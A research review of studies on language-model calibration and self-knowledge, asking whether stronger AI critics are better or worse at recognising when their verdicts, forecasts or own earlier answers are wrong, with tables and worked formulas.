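More capable models aren't consistently better at telling when they are wrong. Among older open models, the confidence of the more accurate ones was a better guide to whether they were right, but tests of newer models found no general improvement with size or release date. Most of these studies had models answer questions or write code, so they provide only indirect evidence about critics. A model could predict quite well which of its own programs will fail and still be unable to tell when it has missed a bug in someone else's. Forecasts made before a task are relevant to the third version of the claim, about predicting one's own success. Confidence ratings given after an answer are closer to the first version, about a critic's confidence in its verdicts. None of the studies tests for an own-error effect.

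Li and Steyvers found the closest link between accuracy and confidence sensitivity. They used another team's data on 102 variants from nine families of open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each variant had answered 10,000 multiple-choice reading questions, and its token probabilities served as its confidence. The correlation between accuracy and sensitivity, measured by AUROC₂, was 0.84, although a few Llama variants had low accuracy but high sensitivity.

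This counts against a trade-off for anyone who only needs useful confidence figures, since the more accurate models' figures were also a better guide to their errors. It doesn't show that those models used their information better, because even the ideal critic's AUROC₂ rises with skill and the correlation doesn't correct for this. The 102 variants also aren't independent, since some differ only in prompt format.

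### Forecasts before and during a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models predict whether they would succeed at tasks before attempting them. In the first of three experiments, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 Python programming tasks and estimated their probability of solving each one in a single attempt. Each model also attempted the tasks separately, so the researchers could compare its predictions with its results. They turned off the hidden reasoning that newer models can do before replying, because a model could otherwise solve a task before predicting whether it would succeed.

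Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, as measured by AUROC, but larger and newer models generally had no advantage. The exception was the Claude family, in which overconfidence fell steadily with general capability and AUROC seemed to improve. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The fall in overconfidence alone would be weak evidence, because it could come entirely from greater accuracy, as with the critic that always gives 90%, but a fixed confidence figure can't raise AUROC.

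The second experiment gave the models a chance to learn from experience. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. If the model accepted, it gained a dollar for working code and lost a dollar for code that failed. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed (with small adjustments for two models that came out later), so that each contract had an even chance of success. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would accept half of them and average 50 cents per offer.

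Every model still predicted a success rate above 50% at the ninth contract, even though the record of its past successes and failures stayed in the conversation. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nonetheless made much better decisions by then. Their profits rose a lot, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts, while their ability to tell which tasks they could do barely improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly no profit. More capable models tended to learn more from the record, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

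This experiment also gives some reason to take stated forecasts seriously. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently when its stated probability was above a certain threshold and declined them when it was below. The stated probabilities were too high, but they still predicted the models' decisions.

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs a fault in a real software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (commands that it runs on a computer), and after every call it estimated its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident.

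Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after they submitted their work than after their first step. In the Sonnet models, AUROC, which measures this ability, rose at first and then fell below its starting value. This happened because their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on tasks they went on to fail eventually caught up. Several of them recovered when asked for a final estimate of the finished work. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

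Faulty tests that reject good repairs could account for some of the overconfidence here. But they can't explain why a model's overconfidence grew during a task, because its confidence is compared with the same outcome throughout.

### One attempt or many

A forecast before a task estimates how likely the model is to succeed, while confidence in a finished answer estimates whether that answer is right. If a model solves a problem in 60 attempts out of 100, the correct forecast before an attempt is 60%. Once there is an answer, it is either right or wrong, and a model that could check it perfectly would report 100% or 0%. The same distinction applies to critics. A critic might catch a particular flaw in six runs out of ten, but that rate is different from whether the verdict it has just given is right.

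Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use the name "response calibration" for agreement between confidence and the correctness of one answer. Agreement between confidence and the success rate over many attempts is "capability calibration". If s is the confidence, μ the success rate and o the outcome of a single attempt (1 or 0), then for each question

$$(s-\mu)^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-o)^2\bigr] - \mu(1-\mu)$$

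The left side is the error in the forecast of the success rate. The first term on the right is the expected Brier score for a single attempt, and the last term is the part of that score due to chance in a single attempt. For the problem with a 60% success rate, a forecast of 60% makes the left side zero, but its expected Brier score is still 0.24.

Yang and colleagues estimated success rates by sampling 100 answers to each question from three small open models on seven datasets. For trivia questions where one sampled answer from Olmo-3-7B was wrong, the model's success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do on a given question.

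The first experiment by Barkan and colleagues compared forecasts with single attempts, whose outcomes depend partly on luck. If every task had a true success rate of 60%, a perfect forecaster would forecast 60% every time and have an AUROC of only 50%. The AUROC figures therefore probably understate how good the forecasts were. The finding of overconfidence is more reliable, because luck mostly evens out over 1,140 tasks.

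Yang and colleagues also tested how well models can state their own success rates, and the results varied a lot between models. The confidence gpt-oss-20b stated did better than random numbers on all seven datasets, but Qwen3-8B's did worse than them on the harder factual questions, the hardest mathematics and the harder general exam.

For Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, the best predictor was usually a probe, a simple statistical model that the researchers trained on the network's internal activity as it processed the question. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the mean squared error for Qwen3-8B was 0.41 with stated confidence and 0.06 with the probe. Part of the probe's advantage came from training on examples with known results, but when the researchers used such examples to rescale the stated confidence, the error was still 0.13. So the network seems to contain information about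 its chances of being right that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, much as the paper on epistemic akrasia argues. But a probe might only be detecting how hard a question is for language models in general.

### Easy and hard tasks

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. On standard tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as models got larger. On hard tasks, taken from benchmarks that still challenge leading models, a substantial gap remained even for large models.

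Models could produce the same pattern by always giving high confidence ratings. If larger models get most standard tasks right but still fail many hard ones, the gap between confidence and accuracy will nearly close on the standard tasks and stay wide on the hard ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's size and its average confidence, so most of the improvement on standard tasks probably comes from greater accuracy, with little change in how models rate themselves.

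The models also rated six other things, including the effort a task had required and their ability to do it. Effort usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Replacing confidence with each model's best single rating raised AUROC by seven to ten points on average. Some of that gain comes from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, but effort also improved predictions when combined with confidence. An experiment that asks critics only how confident they are could therefore underestimate what they can report about their likely mistakes.

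Another test let six of the models decline hard questions. Gemini 3.0 Flash was the most accurate when it had to answer everything (52%), but it was the worst at declining the questions it would have got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on only 28% but was the best at declining. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have failed with the share of its failures that it declined. Claude's best score was 0.59 and Gemini's was 0.07. The trade-off these two models suggest did not hold for Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, which were about as accurate as Claude but scored below 0.2. A model that fails more often can also reach a high F1 more easily. Gemini's ratings before it answered contained information about its chances, but it rarely used them to decide whether to decline.

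Very few of the tasks resemble critique, but the researchers had three other language models sort them by the type of thinking they require. These three models agreed only moderately. Failures were easier to predict on tasks that involve evaluating something than on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Finding an error in a proof involves both, so it isn't clear which result applies better to critics.

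AI companies' own honesty tests also need careful interpretation. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises part of the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The card reports tests of how often the model hallucinates, or makes things up, about facts and about its inputs, and whether it resists false premises and pressure to back down. Claude Mythos Preview did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure. The card's definition of honesty includes calibration, but a lower rate of made-up facts doesn't measure calibration. A model could make up fewer facts because it knows more or declines more questions, and still be just as confident in its remaining errors.

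### A shared sense of difficulty

Even a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy may not know anything about itself in particular. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested for such self-knowledge in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge whether it can answer each question, without attempting it, better than a signal shared by all models would allow. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, accepted only "yes" or "no", and tested the models on the same questions.

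Moran and Whiting started with how the models' answers relate to one another. If every model ranked the questions from easy to hard in the same order and answered "yes" up to some cut-off, then whenever two models disagreed, the "yes" would come from the one that answers "yes" more often overall. They used tetrachoric factor analysis, which estimates the hidden scales behind yes-or-no answers. On general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD benchmark, one shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The pattern was weaker for legal questions and a mixed academic exam. On mathematics and scientific coding, the models didn't share a single scale, and the method's assumptions didn't hold well enough for firm conclusions.

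The correlation between the main confidence scale and the main performance scale measures how well the models' shared sense of difficulty matched how hard the questions were. It was 0.59 across all the SQuAD questions, but fell to 0.23 for contentious ones, for which between 10% and 90% of models answered "yes" and between 10% and 90% gave the right answer. So the shared sense of difficulty was most accurate for questions that almost all or almost none of the models could answer, where a warning is least useful for choosing between models.

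The most direct test compares models in pairs. Suppose model A answers "yes" to a question and model B answers "no". If both know their own abilities, A should do better than B on questions like this. Let c be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let p be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each question, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta c = c_A - c_B, \qquad \Delta p = p_A - p_B$$

and then measured the rank correlation between the two differences, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 0.072 on the MATH dataset.

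Even these small values mostly reflected differences in overall accuracy. A model that always answers "no" would get a high τ when paired with a strong, well-calibrated one, even though it can't distinguish one question from another. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

The exception on MATH came from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. There was no significant relationship in pairs where both models or neither had it. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it and reported the result. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using its ability rather than assessing it. That difference might not matter to someone who wants to know which answers to trust.

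The researchers also shuffled the questions separately for each model. Each model's confidence stayed matched with its own correctness, but the two models being compared no longer faced the same question, so subtracting one's confidence from the other's no longer cancelled out their shared sense of difficulty. On SQuAD, this made τ much higher than in the real data, which suggests that most of each model's calibration comes from knowledge of difficulty that other models also have.

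Other models' answers can predict a model's success better than its own answers do. In seven combinations of model and benchmark, Moran and Whiting asked a model the same confidence question 20 times and used its share of "yes" answers to predict its success. The average answer across all the models predicted success better in six cases and nearly tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, AUROC was 0.62 with its own answers and 0.75 with the average. Averaging over many models reduces noise, so this doesn't prove that a model has no special knowledge of itself.

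The pairwise test could also miss weak self-knowledge. If two models both answer "yes", Δc is zero even if one would have stated 95% confidence and the other 55%. This is probably common, because overconfident models often answer "yes". The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large model-specific signal in yes-or-no answers than against a small one in finer confidence ratings.

### Is good calibration self-knowledge?

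This report counts calibration as a kind of self-knowledge, but a model can be well calibrated without any special access to its own abilities. It could forecast its results from a sense of which questions are hard and a reasonable estimate of its average score. Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment can't distinguish this from knowledge of a model's own abilities, because nearly all the tasks were ones that every model had solved or every model had failed. Knowing what language models in general can do was therefore enough to forecast the results.

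When someone relies on a single critic, the source of its confidence hardly matters, as long as the confidence is lower when the critic is wrong. The source matters more when two critics disagree. If one simply has a lower threshold for stating high confidence, trusting the more confident critic won't help. A critic with only a general sense of difficulty would rightly be less confident about hard proofs, but its confidence wouldn't help identify mistakes that it makes and other critics don't.

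Bhattacharyya and colleagues found some signs of model-specific information in models' self-ratings. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, as you'd expect if effort ratings depend on what a model can do. Competence ratings such as effort mostly still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for prompt length, response length and outside ratings of difficulty. They call this evidence preliminary. The outside ratings may be a poor measure of how hard a task is for language models, so the remaining link between self-ratings and failure could partly reflect general difficulty.

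The two studies also measured confidence at different times. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' models usually rated themselves after answering, whereas Moran and Whiting wanted to exclude anything a model could learn from an attempt. A critic normally states its confidence after working through a solution, so it could take into account a step it failed to follow. Its confidence in a verdict could therefore still contain information about that critic, even if models can't predict their own particular strengths.

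### Confidence as a habit

Some differences between models seem to be habits of expression. In Moran and Whiting's data, models that answered "yes" more often than others on one benchmark tended to do so on the rest (the median correlation between benchmarks was about 0.5). Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

A very narrow test of six models found large differences in average confidence that were only weakly related to correctness. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave the models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to an author aged 17, 28 or 45. The answers run against stereotype, as the 17-year-old wrote the most formal one and the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Random matching would be right a third of the time. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from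 the version without background information, and the correlations combine four versions of the task.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

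The most accurate model was underconfident by 27 points, and the least accurate one had the highest confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was almost the same as its accuracy, but its confidence did not predict which of its answers were right. Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

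GPT-5.6 Sol was 38 points more accurate than GPT-4o and 22 points less confident on average, and it sometimes declined to guess an author's age. But DeepSeek V4, which is also much newer than GPT-4o, was about as inaccurate and as confident as GPT-4o. After Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek's explanations mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model's. So a model's fluent explanation of a mistake that someone has pointed out is poor evidence that it could have recognised the mistake itself.

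The study's 3,225 scored responses all concern the same three texts, so a negative correlation could come largely from one misleading text that a model kept misjudging with high confidence. The three matches in a session also depend on one another, because each age can be used only once. This makes the correlations less certain than they would be with 3,225 independent responses. The results show that a model's confidence can fail to signal its mistakes when surface features are misleading, but not how often this happens. A polished but flawed proof might mislead a critic similarly, though guessing an author's age is a very different task from finding an error.

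## How confident are critics when they miss a flaw?

The evidence so far doesn't show that better critics are more overconfident when they miss a flaw. In the largest comparison, the more accurate critics are also better calibrated, and their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones more clearly. But nearly all the critics are about equally confident, so much of the better calibration comes from accuracy alone. Several other studies either report a "confidence" that measures something else or have no answer key to check the verdicts against. This evidence concerns the first version of the claim, about a critic's confidence in its verdicts.

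### Fourteen critics with nearly the same confidence

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 critics on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle mistake. The critic is asked to pick the better answer, so picking the flawed one is equivalent to missing the flaw. Being generally lenient or harsh doesn't help a critic choose between two answers, so accuracy is a fairly direct measure of skill.

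The researchers measured confidence by the level each critic stated, by agreement over ten runs and, for eight critics, by token probabilities. With stated confidence, the expected calibration error was about 39 points for GPT-4o, 57 for GPT-4.1-nano and 74 for Mistral-Nemo. With the other two methods, the errors were larger for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano and above 64 points for Mistral-Nemo.

Accuracy and calibration improve together across the whole group. The rank correlation between high accuracy and low calibration error is 0.92 with stated confidence, 0.89 with repeated runs and 0.98 with token probabilities. Here are eight of the 14 critics, with stated confidence:

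| Critic | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 points | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 points | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 points | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 points | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 points | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30 points | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 points | 84% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 points | 95% |

The last column, which adds each critic's calibration error to its accuracy, explains most of the pattern. This sum is the highest average confidence the critic could have, because calibration error is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the critic is overconfident at every confidence level, the sum is exactly its average confidence. For 13 of the 14 critics, the sum falls between 82% and 95%, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. This is close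 to the earlier example of a critic that always reports 90% confidence.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception. It was less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini but also less confident, and its calibration error was lower on both measures, stated confidence and repeated runs.

In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues changed critics' accuracy directly by showing 12 of them other critics' verdicts, confidence figures and explanations before asking for a decision. Ten became more accurate and better calibrated. GPT-4o's accuracy didn't change, DeepSeek-R1's fell by eight points, and both became worse calibrated. Afterwards, accuracy and calibration error added up to between 87% and 95% for each of the 12 critics. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy rose by 47 points and its calibration error fell by 54, which is about what you'd expect if it had mostly kept stating the same high confidence while being right more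 often.

Calibration error also depends on how confidence is measured. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64% of pairs with both methods, but its calibration error was 18 points when it stated its confidence and 35 points when the researchers estimated its confidence from ten runs. It evidently gave the same verdict in nearly every run while stating a confidence well below 100%.

Six of the 14 critics scored below 50%, which is strange because guessing between two answers should be right half the time. A critic may have had to pick the correct answer in both orders of presentation to get credit, in which case guessing would score 25%. The calibration errors would then be too large, because the critic stated its confidence in a single choice but was scored on two. For example, a critic that was right 70% of the time in each order, independently, would score 49%. It's also possible that the flawed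 answers in JudgeBench mislead weak critics.

### Confidence in right and wrong verdicts

Calibration error averages over all verdicts, so it doesn't say how confident the critics were when they chose the flawed answer. Tian and colleagues also report how many verdicts came with a confidence within ten points of either end of the scale, and how many of those were right. Nearly all of these verdicts should be at the top end, since a critic with less than 10% confidence in its choice would normally pick the other answer. Combining these figures with overall accuracy shows how often each critic was very confident when right and when wrong:

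| Critic | Accuracy | Very confident when right | Very confident when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 72–81% | 27–34% | at least 38 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 71% | 43% | 28 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 50% | 17% | 33 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 55% | 34% | 21 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 3% | 2% | 2 points |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 86% | 90% | −4 points |

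(The two strongest critics share a row because their results appear under each other's names in one of the paper's tables.)

A critic's skill has no simple relationship with how often it is very confident when wrong. Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4.1-nano were both poor critics, but Mistral-Nemo was very confident in 250 of its 279 wrong verdicts and GPT-4.1-nano in only four of its 256. The two strongest critics were very confident in their mistakes more often than GPT-4.1 was. That does not necessarily mean they knew less about their own mistakes, because they were also very confident in far more of their right verdicts, and even an ideal critic's confidence when it misses a flaw rises with skill.

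The difference between the last two rates is a rough measure of confidence sensitivity, and it grows with accuracy across all seven critics. GPT-4.1 was right on 83% of its very confident verdicts and 51% of the rest, so someone could have accepted the first group and checked the second. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20% of its very confident verdicts and 26% of the rest. As with AUROC₂, part of the growth is due to skill alone, and a single cut-off measures GPT-4.1-nano poorly because it gave only seven very confident verdicts. But the growth is evidence against strong critics being unusually blind to their mistakes, since that should make the difference shrink as accuracy rises.

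*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo et al., 2023) also reported that models judged answers less accurately on the problems they were most uncertain about. This suggests that a model's uncertainty about a problem helps predict where its critique will fail.

### Believing answers that are false

In JudgeBench, the critic always sees a correct answer next to the flawed one. A critic that sees only one answer can accept everything, and some models come close. In Michael and colleagues' test with ready-made answers, 52% of the answers were correct after the researchers removed unusable responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated them 96% likely to be correct on average.

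Even if Sonnet 4 gave every correct answer 100%, it must have given the false ones at least 91% on average to reach this overall average. The same calculation gives a minimum of 76% for Claude Haiku 3 and 51% for GPT-4o. For OpenAI's o3, whose overall average was 54%, the minimum is 4%, so we can't tell from its average how confident it was in the false answers.

The prompt may have encouraged Sonnet 4 to accept the answer. It presented the answer, which came from the dataset, as the model's own best attempt and included an instruction not to change it. Sonnet 4 may therefore have been keeping to what it believed was its own answer. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 60% with the same prompt.

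The researchers gave the same models ordinary questions as well, which makes it possible to compare judging with answering. Averaged over the 11 models, the calibration error was:

| Task | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Science trivia | 7 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 11 points |
| Reading comprehension | 15 points |
| Judging ready-made answers | 18 points |
| Logic puzzles | 30 points |

A model's calibration when answering questions is a poor guide to its calibration as a critic. Ranked by calibration error, the models came in a very different order when judging than on the other tasks, though judging wasn't the worst task for calibration. Sonnet 4 had the largest error when judging (45 points), but its error on true-or-false trivia was among the smallest (8 points). On reading comprehension it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 99%. o3 had the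 smallest error when judging (2 points) and the largest on science trivia (15 points), where it was right 98% of the time but stated only 83% confidence.

The four models that answered questions most accurately (o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models) all had calibration errors of 11 points or less when judging answers. Sonnet 4, the next most accurate, had by far the largest calibration error. This is some evidence against a general trade-off, but it relates calibration in judging to skill at answering questions, not skill at finding errors. The test can't measure that skill, because its "accuracy" figure for judging is the share of supplied answers that are correct, which is the same for every model. A critic that gave every answer a 52% chance of being correct would have almost no calibration error, even though it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

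### When low confidence means a missed error

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave ten models a much harder critique task in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 scientific papers with 91 errors, all acknowledged by the papers' authors and serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The models read the text and figures and listed every error they could find. The best model, o3, found 21% of the known errors per run on average, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 10% and 3%.

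The researchers describe the models' confidence as close to zero, and take this as a sign that they are unreliable. But they didn't ask the models how confident they were. They ran each model eight times on each paper, counted the number of runs c that found a given known error, and calculated

$$\hat{p} = 1 - \frac{\binom{8-c}{K}}{\binom{8}{K}}$$

This estimates the chance that at least one of K new runs would find the error. With K = 4, the estimate is 50% for an error found in one of eight runs, 79% for an error found in two, and zero for an error found in none.

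That zero means almost the opposite of a stated confidence of zero. If a critic reads a flawed paper eight times and finds no errors each time, the usual repeated-sampling method puts its confidence that the paper is sound at 100%, while SPOT puts its confidence at 0% because it never found the error. Near-zero values on SPOT therefore show that the models missed most errors most of the time, but they could have been hesitant about those papers or completely sure of them. For example, after the researchers corrected some errors in the text conversion, o3 reported no errors in a mathematics paper that its authors had withdrawn because of a hidden assumption. SPOT's confidence measure doesn't show how sure o3 was of that verdict.

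Son and colleagues found only a weak relationship between this confidence and the share of errors found in at least one of four runs. When K is 4, the formula's average over errors estimates that same share, so the two should agree almost by construction. A gap between them can't show that a model misjudged itself, because neither number measures the model's judgement of its own reliability.

The repeated runs show how consistent the critics were. If o3 had the same 18% chance of finding every error in each run, four runs would find about 56% of them. They found 38%, so o3 must have found some errors repeatedly and missed others almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's four runs found 26%, close to the 28% expected if every error were equally easy for it to find. Running a critic several times therefore helps less than it seems to when the critic consistently misses certain errors, and agreement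 between the runs can't reveal those errors.

The false alarms on SPOT could sound authoritative, so fluent, definite wording is a poor substitute for a measured confidence. In a materials science paper, o3 reported that the authors recommended an acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M but used 0.2 M in their experiments, which it said undermined their claim. There was no contradiction, because the lower range was the concentration in the final mixture and 0.2 M was the concentration of the acid before mixing.

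### Confidence that someone else will fix the bug

*A-PROS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares a critic's confidence with a different outcome, whether the next program written after its advice succeeds. GPT-4 or GPT-5 writes a program for a competitive programming problem and submits it to an online judge, which runs it on hidden tests. If the program fails, one of three critics (Codestral-2508, Llama-3.3-70B or DeepSeek-R1) diagnoses the fault and advises the solver, which tries again, up to three times. *A-PROS* defines calibration error as the difference between the critic's expressed confidence and the rate at which the solver's next attempt succeeds.

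A critic can be right about the bug and still do badly on this measure, because the attempt counts as a failure unless the whole program passes. The solver might misunderstand the advice, or fix that bug and leave another.

Most attempts that followed a critique failed. On 200 problems from the Codeforces website, with DeepSeek-R1 as the critic, GPT-5 succeeded in 41 of 425 attempts (9.6%) and GPT-4 in 33 of 504 (6.5%). A critic that expressed 80% confidence in every diagnosis would have a calibration error of about 70 points with GPT-5 as the solver and 73 with GPT-4, even if every diagnosis was correct. The error would be large because the solvers rarely succeed, and slightly larger with GPT-4 because it is the weaker solver, even though the critic is the same.

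With success rates this low, ranking critics by calibration error mostly ranks them by how little confidence they report. If one critic usually reports 60% confidence and another 80%, the first will have the lower calibration error with both solvers. A stable ranking across solvers would suggest that the critics' usual confidence levels are stable, but it wouldn't show that the first critic reports lower confidence when its diagnosis is wrong.

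The critics' skill is also hard to rank. DeepSeek-R1 helped solve the most problems with both solvers, followed by Llama and then Codestral. On problems from the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the totals with GPT-5 as the solver were 90, 87 and 85 out of 167. On the Codeforces problems, no difference between critics was statistically significant. Tabassum and colleagues argue that the consistent order is good evidence of a real ranking, but the comparisons aren't independent, because the same critics worked on the same problems. The critics also knew that every program they saw had failed, so they had no chance to mistake a flawed program for a correct one.

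### Confident critics without an answer key

Critics often judge work that has no reference answer. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three critics assessed 1,602 attempts by nine models to carry out real requests from users of a scientific research service. The critics opened the files each attempt produced, scored the work on up to eight qualities, decided whether the user would be satisfied without follow-up, and stated their confidence in the assessment.

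Average confidence was 92% for GPT-5.6-Sol, 86% for Grok 4.5 and 83% for Qwen3.8-Max. Only 1.5% of all assessments had confidence below 70%. No human scored any of the work, so the study can't show whether the critics' confidence was justified or which critic was best.

The critics' disagreements limit how accurate they can have been. GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3.8-Max gave opposite answers to the yes-or-no question about satisfaction on 498 of the 1,602 attempts, or 31%. If the question has a right answer, one of them was wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 31%. If their average confidence of 92% and 83% matched their accuracy, their error rates would be 8% and 17%, which add up to only 25%. At least one of them must therefore have been overconfident, if the confidence they stated applies to this question. It may not, because each critic gave one figure for its whole assessment.

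GPT-5.6-Sol was both the most confident critic and the one most often in the minority. It disagreed with both of the others on 336 attempts, and in 311 of those it alone rejected the work. It may have been too harsh and overconfident, or it may have found problems the others missed. A majority vote can't show which explanation is right, because two lenient critics will outvote a strict one whether or not the strict one is correct.

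Across all the assessments, critics tended to be more confident when they gave lower scores (a correlation of −0.34). If critics were less sure when they passed work than when they rejected it, their confidence would be a useful warning sign. But some of the correlation probably comes from one critic, GPT-5.6-Sol, which gave the lowest scores and stated the highest confidence.

The critics ranked the work similarly but disagreed about how good it was. The average rank correlation between two critics' scores was 0.83, but their mean scores ranged from 5.4 to 6.4 out of 10. The benchmark defines 8 as work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. GPT-5.6-Sol gave none of the nine models an average score of at least 8, while each of the other critics gave two models an average above 8.

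This difference between order and level also matters for tests on contested arguments, where even experts disagree. LMCA, one such test, scores a critic by the correlation between its ratings and those of experts. Suppose experts rate four arguments 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a critic rates them 7, 8, 9 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the critic's average is 8.5 and the experts' is 5. A critic that rated everything far too low could get the same score. A high correlation therefore shows that a critic can tell better arguments from worse ones, but not that its ratings are at the right level. It also doesn't measure how sure the critic is of any rating, so a ranking of critics by this score can't support or refute a trade-off with calibration.

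### How the studies compare

None of these five studies had critics of clearly different skill judge sound and flawed work one piece at a time and recorded a confidence figure for each verdict. Tian and colleagues come closest, but their critics always compared two answers instead of deciding whether a single one was sound.

| Study | Critique task | Skill measure | Confidence measure | Critics | Association between skill and self-knowledge |
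|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Choose between a correct and a flawed answer | Accuracy | Stated number, agreement over ten runs, token probabilities | 14 (8 for token probabilities) | Positive for calibration, largely because confidence barely varies; positive for a rough measure of sensitivity |
| Michael and colleagues | Judge one ready-made answer | None | Stated probability that the answer is correct | 11 | Unknown |
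| Son and colleagues | Find known errors in scientific papers | Share of known errors found; share of reports that match one | How often eight runs find a known error | 10 (6 for confidence) | None can be tested, because the confidence measure is itself a measure of skill |
| Tabassum and colleagues | Diagnose programs that failed | Problems the solver goes on to solve | Expressed confidence, compared with the solver's next attempt | 3 | Unclear, because the critics differ too little in skill |
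| Brueckner and colleagues | Score scientific work without an answer key | None | Stated number | 3 | Unknown |

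## Do stronger critics accept more of their own wrong answers?

Stronger solvers seem to accept more of their own wrong answers, but this could be largely because the mistakes they still make are harder for any critic to catch. When researchers had six models judge the same wrong answers, each model was more likely to accept its own, so the own-error effect seems to exist. There is no good evidence that it grows with critique skill. These studies address the second version of the claim, about whether a critic notices errors in its own earlier work. None reports the critics' confidence, so they can't show whether strong critics are overconfident about their own errors.

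The best evidence for a trade-off comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). It tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, and puzzles such as Sudoku. Each model answered questions as a solver and judged answers as a critic. The prompt presented each answer as a student's work and asked the critic to reason step by step before calling it correct or incorrect.

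Lu and colleagues grouped the verdicts by whether the answer came from the critic itself, another model in its family (related models of different sizes), or a model from another family. They compared each critic's miss rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, with its accuracy as a solver. The more accurate solvers accepted a larger share of their own and their family's wrong answers, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. This comparison covers the 21 models with post-training, the further training that teaches a text predictor to follow instructions and, in the newer families, to reason at length before answering.

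A critic can miss more errors without losing skill if it becomes more lenient. A critic that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.4. If it accepted 95% and 60% instead, its d′ would still be about 1.4, but it would miss twice as many errors. A general shift towards leniency should also raise the miss rate on other families' answers, but that rate fell slightly, so any extra leniency must apply mainly to the critic's own answers and its family's.

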